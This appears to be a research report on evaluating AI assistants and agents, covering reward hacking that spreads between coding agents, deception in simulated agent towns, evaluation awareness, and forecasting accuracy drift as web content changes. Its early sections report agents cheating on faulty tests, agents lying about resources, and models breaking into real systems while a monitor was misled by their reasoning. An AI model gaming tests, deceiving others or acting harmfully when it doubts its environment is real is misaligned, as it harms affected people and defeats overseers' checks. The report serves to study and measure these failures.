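Every agent received a programming problem in which one visible test expected a wrong answer, so a correct solution would fail. The instructions forbade tailoring code to the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. Honest agents submitted correct code or reported the fault, while cheating agents wrote code that returned the wrong answer to pass the test.

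Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. In teams, they could open a file showing their teammates' earlier code, which software had labelled "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it did not. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Those two figures appear to come from teams in which cheats arose spontaneously, so some of the gap may reflect problems that made every team member more likely to cheat. A later experiment removed this doubt by controlling the number of accepted cheats in the file.

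| Model | No accepted cheats | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

The high starting rate for gpt-5.6-luna probably comes from one sentence telling agents that code passing the visible tests is accepted. In another experiment, 30 of 68 lone agents cheated after reading that sentence, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty file and no such sentence.

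The results depend heavily on the model. About 80% of the agents ran on gpt-5.6-luna. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) also found large differences between models, but in that study an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did, so an evaluator can't assume that one developer's models are immune.

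Rejecting cheats did not reliably stop later agents from cheating. When Vaid had an AI reviewer grade the code, the reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat also cheated. Agents may take an accepted cheat as permission, but seeing any cheat also shows them how to do it, and in these problems the cheat was the only code that passed.

On a second problem with an empty file, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had not. The influence faded when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, where the rates were 39% and 32%.

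Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the unlabelled code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others. Vaid chose where to put the first cheater but not who cheated later, so this gap may overstate the effect of having a cheating neighbour. The spread of cheating over time is better evidence. Cheating reached 30% after three rounds where the planted honest agents stayed silent, but stayed at 12% where they posted warnings about the faulty test.

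### Shared records and ordinary web pages

These experiments hold the model (M) fixed and change its environment (E). They show that a model that behaves well alone may behave badly among other agents' work. The closest real equivalents to these test environments are shared repositories, task logs and team memories, so the charity should worry most about its booking software.

The experiments provide much less evidence about the web pages that the health assistant reads. A web page rarely contains a worked answer to the exact task, and almost never carries approval from the system that will grade the model. In the condition closest to web text, a lone agent was shown a working cheat as an anonymous snippet. This raised cheating from 4 of 60 agents to 12 of 60, a real but far smaller effect.

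Attributing that snippet to a teammate whose work had passed made no difference, so approval can't fully explain the larger effect in teams. Who wrote the cheat may also matter. In 48 of 84 cases, agents copied cheats that other agents had written, but they copied the experimenters' cheats in only 11 of 84. Evaluators who write the bad examples by hand may therefore underestimate how often agents copy cheats.

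### Longer runs in a shared world

Vaid's agents worked for a few rounds, while those in *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) spent 15 days in simulated towns. Each town had ten agents, with more than 120 tools, lasting memories and a town hall where they could vote on rules. Four towns each used a different model, and a fifth mixed all four. The rules prohibited theft, violence, arson and deception.

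This evidence is weaker because figures are available for so few runs. Akkil and colleagues ran each town several times and describe the broad outcomes as consistent, but they report figures from only one run of each, five in total. The table gives thefts, assaults and arson as a percentage of all actions.

| Model | Town with only this model | Mixed town |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5.3% | 4.2% |
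| Grok 4.1 Fast | 4.6% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0.04% |

Akkil and colleagues suggest that agents adapt to the norms around them. The Grok figures fit this idea, but all the agents in the Grok-only town died within four days, so the two rates cover different periods. Claude's increase consists of three acts by one agent. Akkil and colleagues present the results as illustrations, not causal claims.

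The study is more useful for showing that counting only prohibited actions can miss other misconduct. The Claude town had no thefts, assaults or arson, but it had the most confirmed deception. In 18 cases, its agents deceived others about their resources, typically by claiming to have no credits when the town's ledger showed that they did.

Automatic scoring of speech was unreliable. A language model flagged 28 apparent deceptions in the mixed town, but the researchers could confirm only 12 against the logs. In some of the false alarms, agents were truthfully reporting a theft.

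### Proposals for testing whole systems

Several researchers want evaluators to test a model together with its surroundings. Vaid recommends letting agents see other agents' graded work during evaluations. Akkil and colleagues argue that safety certification should place a model in a representative mixture of other models. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* gives a practical reason to include the repository. It found that the variance between repositories in the time taken to resolve pull requests was 1.76 times as large for agents' pull requests as for people's.

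The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Sandboxes and Testbeds*, a call for research proposals, seeks environments where many agents interact over long periods with realistic tools, memory and economic limits. These environments should be safe, reproducible and externally valid, so that researchers can state when to trust a simulated result. Projected environments need the same properties. The call also suggests using small models as cheap stand-ins for leading ones, but this would be risky when measuring conduct, because Vaid and Hu both found that models differ widely in what they copy.

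Real incidents are a poor substitute for such experiments. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation exchanged messages through a shared server, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for AI models. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* points out that agents probably found the messages only if they were already looking for ways to cheat. We therefore can't tell from the incident how many agents the messages persuaded. Evaluators can measure this in an experiment because they control which agents see the messages.

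### A test that varies the share of accepted shortcuts

No published experiment seems to vary only the fraction of earlier work that contains accepted shortcuts. In Vaid's problems every correct solution failed a test, so a file of honest work consisted of rejected work. The rejection matters because seeing six honest teammates fail raised cheating from zero to 14%.

An evaluator can avoid the problem by taking the earlier work from different tasks with sound tests, where an honest solution and a shortcut both pass. Hu and colleagues found that shortcuts could spread even when the examples came from other tasks. For the charity's booking software, the test might run as follows:

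1. Choose 40 past changes and have coding agents write each one twice, once honestly and once with a shortcut that the project's rules forbid. Both versions must pass the existing tests.
2. Match each pair for topic, length and style of comments, and label both versions "accepted".
3. Build files of ten changes in which 0, 1, 3, 5 or all 10 contain a shortcut. The file with none is the control.
4. Assign agents to the files at random and give each a new task. Half the tasks have an honest solution, and half contain a faulty test that the agent should report.
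5. Have reviewers who don't know which file an agent saw judge its work.

| Outcome | What to count |
|---|---|
| Visible pass rate | Runs that pass the tests the agent can see |
| True pass rate | Solvable tasks on which the code passes hidden tests |
| Shortcut rate | Runs that break the rule |
| Reporting rate | Faulty tests that the agent reports |
| Disclosure | Shortcuts that the agent admits in its closing note |
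| Carry-over | Shortcuts on a second task with no earlier work in view |
| False alarms | Solvable tasks that the agent abandons |

An agent's test pass rate could rise as its conduct gets worse, since cheating is the only way to pass a faulty test. An evaluator who recorded only the pass rate might conclude that the agent works better in a repository full of shortcuts.

Two more versions of the half-shortcut file would help to explain any effect. One would remove the "accepted" labels, and the other would contain shortcuts that can't be used in the new task. Sun and colleagues found that existing vulnerabilities had little influence when they did not apply to the new task. A large effect from the second version would suggest that agents learn that rules are optional, rather than just copying a method.

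Vaid's results suggest that even a small share of accepted shortcuts in a repository could make an agent cheat more often. Suppose an agent opens three changes at random from a large repository where 10% of changes contain accepted shortcuts. The chance that it sees at least one shortcut is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. If it behaved like gpt-4.1, which cheated 9% of the time after seeing none and 86% after seeing one, it would cheat about 30% of the time overall. If half of the changes contained shortcuts, the rate would be about 76%. These are probably overestimates for ordinary work, because Vaid's agents saw cheats on the same problem they were solving.

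Smaller effects take more runs to detect. Vaid mostly used 84 agents per condition. If 10% of agents take shortcuts in the control, an experiment of that size has an 80% chance of detecting a rise of about 17 percentage points. An equal chance of detecting a 5-point rise would require about 690 agents per condition.

### How often models suspect a test

All these measurements depend on the model acting as it would in real use, which it may not do if it recognises that it is being tested. Researchers measure this recognition, called evaluation awareness, either by counting how often a model mentions unprompted that it might be in a test or by asking it to tell test transcripts from real ones.

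The first measure, how often models mention that they might be in a test, varies widely. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) placed models in simulated research jobs at an AI company. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned the possibility in 36.3% of cases when it reasoned before acting, and a pre-release Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 17.1%. *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark of dangerous requests, found suspicion in 19% of single-reply episodes but only 6% of those in which the model controlled a simulated robot. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found extremely low rates in its own environments. The paper treats these rates as a lower limit on how often models notice a test, because a model may notice without mentioning it.

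When researchers ask directly, models can often distinguish tests from real conversations. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 746 transcripts. For a random pair of one test and one real conversation, the weakest models rated the test as more test-like about 76% of the time and the best about 89%, where guessing would give 50%. Among each developer's models, the newest was the best at this.

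Evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. In *SayDo*, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of episodes in which it suspected a test and 39% of the others, though the two groups of episodes may have differed in other ways. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites stronger evidence from an experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a testing organisation, in which suppressing a model's reasoning about being tested increased its covert misbehaviour. But *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work on openly available models in which adding or removing such reasoning had little or no effect on their answers.

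### Models that took the real world for a simulation

Those comparisons mostly suggest that models behave better when they suspect a test. Anthropic's September 2026 report on four security incidents shows that this suspicion can also make them behave worse. During cybersecurity exercises, Claude models broke into real companies' systems. The models had been told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

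In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed. In its written reasoning, the model repeatedly called the internet a simulation. Anthropic later showed it each piece of evidence from that session separately, and it judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system. During the incident, it had clearly judged the evidence that way in only about 1% of its steps.

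The stated belief may not have driven the behaviour. When Anthropic replayed the moment before the model committed to its plan and added signs that the target was real, the model acknowledged that possibility in 88% of runs, up from 11%, but went ahead about as often as before. Only an unambiguous statement that the system was on the public internet stopped it from taking the original route.

Anthropic rebuilt an exercise as a simulation, and Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The two newer models took such actions only after correctly stating that the environment was fake, so Anthropic can't be sure how they would behave in a real system. A projected environment can run into the same difficulty if the model recognizes that it is artificial.

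Scorers should judge a model's actions separately from its explanations for them. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions during the incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as unreal. With the reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about 50%.

### Checking whether a projected environment is realistic

Souly and colleagues distinguish two things that can make a model suspicious, an unusual task and an environment that looks fake. They reran tasks from their own staff's real use of Claude Code in their simulated environment. The best model could tell the simulated sessions from the real ones only 62% of the time, so the environment itself was fairly convincing. Models still recognised the scenarios that offered a chance to sabotage research.

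In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) tried to make simulated tests more realistic. They had the tested model criticise each step of the simulation, revised the step, and kept the most realistic version. They then paired each finished test with a real conversation and asked the model which looked more realistic. If the model couldn't tell them apart, it would pick the test half the time.

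| Tested model | Original simulation chosen | After revision |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |

Even the improved tests were easy to recognise as tests. They were longer, less blatant and more gradual than the originals. This added realism increased worrying behaviour in three of the models and reduced it in GPT-5.5. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, more often went along with harm hidden in routine work, while GPT-5.5 had fewer occasions for the drastic actions that the blunter tests had provoked.

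The charity can run a similar check on its health index by adding generated pages to an older, mostly human-written copy until the synthetic share matches today's 18%. It would then ask the assistant the same questions using each index and see whether the assistant can tell the two sets of transcripts apart. The same assistant should produce both sets, since Li and colleagues found that the model behind a transcript affects how real it looks. If the assistant easily identifies the transcripts from the altered copy, the generated pages need improvement before the charity projects them to 2028.

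The 2028 version can't be compared in this way, and some of what looks strange in it will be accurate. In one of Anthropic's simulated scenarios, a model treated a date in August 2026 as a sign that the scenario was fake because it assumed the year was 2025. An assistant that the charity approves in 2026 may react the same way to genuine pages in 2028. Souly and colleagues argue that a test can still represent deployment if the same features would raise the same suspicion in deployment. The charity should therefore keep the future dates and new drug names, and remove only features that real pages would lack, such as identical layouts.

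The test of accepted shortcuts should also measure how often agents voice suspicion that they are being tested. If suspicion is equally common in every version, it may distort the overall shortcut rate more than the differences between versions. But a file in which all ten changes break the rules may look like a trap. If agents voice more suspicion as the share of rule-breaking changes rises, the evaluator can't attribute the whole change in conduct to the shortcuts.

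## Comparing projections with refreshed benchmarks as predictors of drift

In December 2026 the health charity can estimate its assistant's accuracy in 2028 in three ways. It can assume that the latest test score will still hold, extend the trend in past scores, or build a projected index and test the assistant with it. The first two need only a refreshed benchmark. The third is justified only if a score from a projected environment comes closer to the later score than the latest score on real data does, which an evaluator can test. A projection should also be more accurate than the extended trend, because extending a trend takes almost no work once the past scores exist.

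### How well the latest score predicts the next one

The best evidence for refreshing benchmarks comes from Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*. They assembled 12 datasets of dated test items, including biomedical questions, patents, court citations and software vulnerabilities, and scored 19 open models on the items from each year. They then predicted each year's score from the scores for earlier years, and each month's score from the scores for earlier months.

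Benchmarks usually average items from all dates into one score. Using only the latest year's score instead cut the average error by about a third, and using only the latest month's cut it by about a fifth. On LiveCodeBench, a refreshed benchmark of programming problems, the latest month's score cut the error by 45.1%. The table gives the average error in points on a 100-point scale.

| Prediction method | Next year, dated datasets | Next month, dated datasets | Next month, LiveCodeBench |
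|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all past scores | 3.1 | 2.2 | 15.5 |
| Latest score | 2.0 | 1.7 | 8.5 |
| Linear trend | 2.8 | 1.5 | 8.5 |
| Simple exponential smoothing | 2.1 | 1.4 | 9.1 |
| Chronos-2 | 1.9 | 1.3 | 8.8 |

The LiveCodeBench errors are large partly because each month has only about 44 problems, so chance alone can move a score by several points. The advantage of the latest score held in several checks. When Thomas and colleagues used only problems published after each model's training data ended, for both the history and the month to be predicted, the latest score still reduced error by 39%.

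Scores also become steadily less accurate as predictors as they age. On LiveCodeBench, a score from one month earlier was off by about 8 points on average, and a score from 12 months earlier by about 19. That favours frequent refreshing, but it also means the latest score will predict next month's results better than those in 2028. The comparison of methods covers only forecasts one month or one year ahead, and the charity needs a forecast two years ahead.

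A more serious limitation for the charity is that the models had no search tool, so although the test items changed from year to year, no model retrieved pages from a changing web. The 2-point yearly error is therefore weak evidence of how fast an assistant's accuracy will drift when its sources change. If drift in search-based answers is equally small, a projection will have to be accurate to within about 2 points to be worth building.

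### Forecasting a score from its history

A time-series forecast treats past scores as a sequence and estimates the next value. Simple exponential smoothing, which dates from the 1950s, keeps a running level and updates it after each test:

new level = α × latest score + (1 − α) × old level

In simple exponential smoothing, the forecast is the current level, a weighted average of past scores. With α at 1, the level equals the latest score, and a smaller α gives older scores more weight. Suppose an assistant scored 80, 78, 79 and 75 in four quarterly tests. With α at 0.5 and a starting level of 80, the level moves to 79, stays there, then falls to 77, which is the forecast for the next quarter. Using the latest score as the forecast gives 75, the average gives 78, and a straight line fitted to the four scores gives 74.5. Which forecast is best depends on whether the last drop was noise or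 the start of a decline.

Chronos-2 is a neural network trained on many kinds of time series, so it can choose a pattern for new data without being fitted to it. In the tests by Thomas and colleagues, it barely improved on the latest score for yearly data but reduced the monthly error by a further 23%. Monthly scores are based on fewer items and are probably noisier, so a method that smooths them has more error to correct. On LiveCodeBench, no forecasting method beat the latest score.

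These results come from tests on past data, whereas two live benchmarks collect forecasts before the outcomes exist, so no forecaster can have seen the answers. In one of them, *Impermanent* (Garza, Rosillo and colleagues, 2026), forecasters predict activity on 400 popular software projects. In results up to February 2026, the historical average again ranked last or nearly last on most measures. Repeating the last seasonal pattern gave a lower typical error than every conventional statistical method, though pretrained networks such as Chronos did better still.

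The other live benchmark, *LiveHouse-TS* (Wen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), scored 12 forecasters on ten live data streams, including river flow, air quality and web traffic. Chronos-2 had ranked first on three static benchmarks for the quality of its uncertainty ranges, but in the live test it ranked seventh among the eight pretrained forecasters on that measure. Its single best guesses remained among the most accurate. The charity could reasonably use such a forecast as its central estimate without trusting the range around it.

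### Rankings can hold while scores fall

To choose between assistants, the charity needs a forecast of which will be best. If it also wants to decide whether any of them is safe enough to use, it needs a forecast of how accurate the best one will be.

In the yearly data, recent scores helped with the first decision, which model to choose. Thomas and colleagues counted how often each method picked a model that was more than two points worse than the best available. Methods that accounted for time roughly halved that rate. On one dataset of scientific papers, a Qwen model was best in ten of the 11 years tested, but the historical average chose a Llama model every year because scores from before Qwen overtook Llama still dominated the average.

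In the monthly data, the latest score predicted accuracy better than the historical average but picked the best model less often. If every model scores five points lower next month because the questions are harder, a method that accounts for this will have a smaller error without ranking the models any better. When Thomas and colleagues removed the part of the error that all models shared, the latest score's advantage shrank from 20% to 3%.

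Retrievers show a similar split. Kuissi, Subrahmanyan and colleagues (2026), in *Still Fresh?*, tested 14 retrievers on 203 questions about LangChain, a toolkit for building software with language models. The retrievers searched ten code repositories as they stood in October 2024 and again in October 2025. To compare the rankings, the study used Kendall's τ:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

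Fourteen retrievers form 91 pairs, so τ can be converted into the number of pairs that swapped places.

| Measure | What it rewards | Kendall's τ | Pairs that swapped | Retrievers whose score fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall@50 | Finding relevant documents in the top 50 | 0.978 | 1 of 91 | 6 of 14 |
| α-nDCG@10 | Relevant, varied documents near the top | 0.846 | 7 of 91 | 12 of 14 |
| Coverage@20 | Supporting every fact the answer needs in the top 20 | 0.692 | 14 of 91 | 8 of 14 |

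The middle row matters most for a safety decision. Twelve of the 14 retrievers got worse at putting relevant, varied documents near the top, and the average score fell from 0.408 to 0.386, yet only seven pairs of retrievers changed order. A charity that checked only whether its retriever still ranked first would have missed the decline. Based on the bottom row, rankings seem less stable when an answer needs several different facts, as many health answers do.

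The study also shows that refreshing a benchmark requires new relevance judgments as well as new documents. LangChain's own repository lost two-thirds of its documents in that year, and some of the material the questions needed appeared in other projects' repositories. Kuissi and colleagues had a language model judge relevance again for the 2025 documents, because a list of relevant documents from 2024 would have counted the new locations as wrong. The results cover one fast-changing subject, and the study did not estimate how much of the 2025 material AI had written.

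### What a projection could add

A refreshed benchmark registers a change only after it has reached real users. That delay matters most when the damage is sudden.

Evaluators can use a trend to predict a gradual decline, but they may miss a threshold. Suppose an assistant reads five pages and gives the answer that most of them support. If each page is wrong independently with the same probability, the assistant's accuracy falls slowly at first and then much faster as that probability rises.

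| Share of pages that are wrong | Assistant's accuracy |
|---|---|
| 10% | 99.1% |
| 20% | 94.2% |
| 30% | 83.7% |
| 40% | 68.3% |

A straight line through the first two rows predicts 84.3% accuracy when 40% of pages are wrong, which is 16 points too high. An evaluator could measure the drop directly by seeding the index until 40% of its pages are wrong. The actual curve would differ because real pages often copy one another's mistakes, but a seeded index can include copying too.

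Past scores may also not reflect the effects of feedback. In Druck and Smith's simulations, about a fifth of the questions that compare named things had collapsed once the model read a single article based on its own answers. If such articles have not yet reached the charity's sources, its past scores will not show this effect. They also will not show the effect of a new retriever that favours AI text.

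Forecasting methods do miss sudden changes. When a river's flow dropped sharply just after the forecast began, all the methods that Wen and colleagues highlighted reacted too slowly. Several also underestimated a steep rise in air pollution. The methods had only past data, whereas someone who knew, for example, that an upstream dam was about to close its gates could have predicted a drop in flow. A projection is useful when the evaluator has that kind of advance knowledge about the web.

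### When the simulation is wrong

A simulation can produce a precise answer about a future that never happens, because an evaluator has to guess the share of synthetic content, the retriever, and the style of models that do not exist yet. The forecast that AI might generate as much as 90% of online content by 2026 shows how wrong such a guess can be.

Past trends can be a poor guide to future change. *Temporal Generalization* (Madaan, Chopra and Cho, 2025) tested whether models could be prepared for future data by averaging their earlier versions or by extrapolating from how their weights had changed during training. None of the methods consistently beat the most recent model on tasks that included news, scientific papers and satellite images. When the researchers used future data to find the best step size for one task, the best step was often shorter than the past trend implied, and sometimes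 in the opposite direction. They conclude that progress depends on finding reasonable assumptions about how data change and stating them. A projected environment states its assumptions, but those assumptions may not be reasonable.

Epidemiologists have tested this kind of conditional prediction at scale. *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response* (Howerton, Contamin et al., 2023) examined 14 published rounds of projections, each with four scenarios covering factors such as vaccine uptake. New variants of the virus overturned the assumptions in seven rounds. On average, an unexpected variant arrived 22 weeks into the projection. A two-year projection of the web could fail in the same way if, for example, a search company began removing most AI-generated pages from its results.

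A simulation can also be wrong even when its assumptions about the future are right. Williams and colleagues predicted that GPT-5.4 would use its browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies. The actual rate was 35.2. Most of their largest errors came from differences between the simulated software and the real product, rather than from changes in what users asked. Without those differences, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold instead of 21-fold.

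The same flaw helps explain why the simulation did worst where little had changed. It beat the assumption of no change in only 3 of the 9 categories whose rates moved by less than a factor of 1.5, because it carried its own errors into cases where last time's rate was nearly right. An evaluator can remove part of such an error by using the simulation to predict the change and not the level:

adjusted projection = latest real score + (simulated future score − simulated present score)

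Suppose the assistant scores 78 on the charity's real index, 74 on a simulated copy of today's index and 69 on the simulated index for 2028. The raw projection is 69, but the simulated copy understates the assistant's current score by four points, so the adjusted projection is 78 + (69 − 74), or 73. This adjustment works only if the simulation's error stays roughly constant as the synthetic share grows. If generated pages are unusually easy for the retriever to find, the error will grow as the charity adds pages.

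### Why a direct test is still missing

Nobody appears to have published a direct comparison of projected environments and refreshed benchmarks as predictors of later scores. Yu and colleagues did not check their seeded pools against a later version of the web. Thomas and colleagues compared ways of forecasting from past scores but did not build a future environment. Williams and colleagues compared a simulation with the assumption of no change, but they replayed recent conversations and changed the model.

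The claim therefore remains untested. Existing evidence does suggest that the latest score should be hard to improve on over a few months or where little changes, and that a projection could help more over several years or near a threshold.

### A hindcast from 2023 to 2026

An evaluator can test the claim before 2028 with a hindcast, which makes a projection using only data available at a past date and checks it against what then happened. *Hindcast* (2026) applies this method to prediction markets whose outcomes are now known. It gives a forecasting model a collection of documents frozen at a chosen past time, then compares the forecast with both the outcome and the market price at that time. The market price is a hard baseline to beat, and the latest benchmark score would be a similarly hard baseline for projections of drift.

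A hindcast for the charity's problem could run as follows, with the end of 2023 as its forecast date:

1. Choose a downloadable model released by that date, such as Llama 2, and keep its weights, instructions and retriever fixed throughout.
2. Write questions on 50 health topics whose correct answers did not change between 2022 and 2026.
3. Score the model on archived web pages from each quarter of 2022 and 2023. The last score is the first prediction for 2026, and a time-series forecast from all eight is the second.
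4. Take human-written pages from before ChatGPT's release. Seed them with pages from generators available in 2023, using only shares and page types that evidence from the time could support.
5. Score the model on the original and seeded versions, and add the difference to its latest real score. This is the third prediction.
6. Publish all three predictions, then score the model on archived pages from 2026.

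The hardest part is keeping later knowledge out of the test. A current model should not write the seeded pages, because its style and facts would come from after 2023. For the time-series forecast, exponential smoothing is a safer choice than Chronos-2, which dates from 2025. The test's designers can also introduce later knowledge, since anyone working in 2026 knows roughly how AI text spread. One remedy is to write a rule for choosing scenarios and apply it to every estimate published before 2024. The rule would have to admit the 90% forecast even though it turned out to be wrong.

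Evaluators might also ask a language model to choose the settings or predict the scores. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) explains why even faint knowledge of the outcome is a problem. If leaked information moves a forecast halfway towards the truth, the error halves. The standard scoring rule uses the squared error, which falls to a quarter of its original size, so half the leaked signal produces three-quarters of the possible false improvement.

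The usual check for leakage compares a model's forecasts for events before and after the end of its training data. Zhang and Stadie applied a version of this check to five leading models, using only events after their training data ended. Four still did significantly better on the earlier events, a difference that the usual check would count as leakage. They did better because they had more information about the period close to their training, which is legitimate. A better check uses a second model that cannot have seen the outcomes but loses accuracy over time at the same rate. Any extra change in the first model's score then estimates leakage.

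### A worked comparison with invented numbers

The next table shows how the results might look for four of the 50 topics. All of its numbers are invented.

| Topic | Latest score, end of 2023 | Time-series forecast for 2026 | Projection for 2026 | Actual score in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug interactions | 78 | 72 | 74 | 71 |
| Vaccines | 84 | 84 | 80 | 84 |
| Herbal remedies | 75 | 74 | 63 | 60 |
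| Diet | 70 | 68 | 60 | 69 |
| Average error | 5.75 | 4.0 | 4.75 | |

A simple measure of a projection's value is its skill:

skill = 1 − (average error of the projection / average error of the other method)

Here the projection was more accurate than the latest score (a skill of 17%) but less accurate than the time-series forecast (−19%). It overstated the decline for vaccines and diet, where hardly anything changed, but it was the only method that predicted the collapse in answers about herbal remedies.

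The ranking of the methods depends on the error measure. Mean squared error gives large misses more weight, and by that measure the projection would come first, with 28.75 against 49.5 for the time-series forecast and 68.75 for the latest score. Squared error may suit the charity better, since an unexpected 14-point fall could hurt more people than several small misjudgements. But the evaluator has to choose the measure before seeing the results, because otherwise they could pick the one that favours the method they prefer.

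Four topics are too few to show whether the projection is more accurate than the latest score. If it were truly more accurate on 70% of topics, an evaluator would need about 50 independent topics for an 80% chance of distinguishing that from a coin toss. Health topics are not fully independent because they share the same web and the same three years, so one change to a search engine could make the projection look good or bad on every topic at once. Repeating the test from the ends of 2024 and 2025 would help, though the history of AI text on the web is still too short for many separate trials.

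### Separating AI text from other changes

A projection may get the 2026 score right for the wrong reason, because the web changes in many ways at once. Thomas and colleagues found that many of these changes began long before chatbots. In three large collections of web text, documents grew longer and the mix of topics shifted almost steadily from 2013. Some of this happened because Common Crawl, the archive that collected the pages, expanded its range of sites in 2017. The estimated amount of AI text rose sharply only after ChatGPT's release.

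A fixed model also becomes outdated. When Thomas and colleagues trained small models on text from single years, the models predicted text from distant years worse than text from nearby ones. Their predictions worsened more when the test text was newer than the training text than when it was older. Accuracy could therefore fall between 2022 and 2026 even if AI had written none of the new text.

Four indexes of equal size can separate the effect of AI text from the rest. The scores are again invented.

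| | Without AI pages | With AI pages from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Human pages from 2022 | 80 | 77 |
| Human pages from 2026 | 76 | 70 |

The total fall is ten points, from 80 to 70. Adding AI pages lowers the score by three points among the older human pages and six among the newer ones, or 4.5 on average. Moving from the older human pages to the newer ones lowers it by four points without AI pages and seven with them, or 5.5 on average. The two averages add up to the total. The difference between three and six would suggest that AI pages do more harm when the human pages around them are newer, perhaps because fewer of those state the main advice plainly.

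The weak point is the index of human pages from 2026, because nobody can identify those pages with certainty. Suppose AI wrote 32.8% of the English pages, and the evaluator removes every page that the detector Open Pangram flags. At the error rates Visokay and colleagues measured, AI would still have written about 12% of the remaining pages, so the comparison would understate the effect of AI text. Evaluators could partly fix this by using pages whose authorship is known without a detector, such as leaflets from a hospital that records who wrote each one.

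The evaluator could also avoid labelling individual pages by comparing kinds of site. Sites ending in .com had about five times the AI share of .gov sites in 2026, so the evaluator could run the same questions separately on each. If accuracy fell by nine points on .com pages and four on .gov pages, the five-point difference would estimate the effect of the additional AI text. This assumes that the two kinds of site would otherwise have changed equally, which is doubtful because commercial sites redesign their pages more often and try harder to attract search traffic. The evaluator can test the assumption on years before 2022. If .com accuracy was already falling faster then, the five-point estimate is too high.

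### Reporting a curve

The charity should report the assistant's accuracy at several synthetic shares and with more than one retriever, because a single projected score doesn't show how much it depends on the assumptions behind it. This invented example uses the shares estimated earlier for the charity's index, which is half .gov and half .com.

| Synthetic share of the index | Meaning | Current retriever | Retriever that favours AI text |
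|---|---|---|---|
| 18% | Today | 80 | 79 |
| 28% | Straight-line projection to August 2028 | 79 | 75 |
| 40% | Faster growth | 77 | 66 |
| 67% | Stress test | 61 | 52 |

If the charity requires a score of at least 75, the current retriever passes at every share of machine-generated content except the one in the stress test. The other retriever passes only up to 28%, where it scores exactly 75. The charity can act on this without knowing which share will prove right. It could require the search supplier to give notice before changing retrievers, and repeat the tests when that happens. An average over the table would match none of the cases and would hide the risk of changing retrievers.

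The shares are scenarios, so the charity shouldn't present them as equally likely or read the middle row as its best guess. The range of a good set of scenarios should at least include what later happens. Howerton and colleagues were able to check 19 of the assumptions in the pandemic projections, and the real value fell between the low and high settings for 14 of them. In every round after the Omicron variant emerged, the hub reserved one of its two main assumptions for the possible arrival of a variant that evades immunity. The charity could likewise reserve one of its assumptions for a possible change of retriever.

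The uncertainty at each point on the curve also matters. The 95% prediction intervals of individual pandemic models typically contained the outcome about 40% of the time. Pooling the models while preserving their disagreements raised this to about 79%. Having two or three teams build the charity's index independently would probably reveal more uncertainty than having one team run its own index many times, because the teams would make different choices about generators and page types.

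A curve also lets the charity find out later what a projection got wrong. Suppose the charity predicted a score of 72 on the assumption of a 40% synthetic share, but the real share was 28% and the real score was 71. If the curve gives 76 at 28%, the charity overestimated the share, which lowered its prediction by four points, and underestimated the harm at the true share by five points. The projection was off by only one point because these errors almost cancelled, which may not happen next time.

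Refreshed tests can show when a curve no longer predicts the assistant's scores. Each quarter, the charity could measure the synthetic share of its index and score the assistant on real pages. If the score falls outside the range the curve gives for that share, the charity should stop using the curve and look for whatever it left out.
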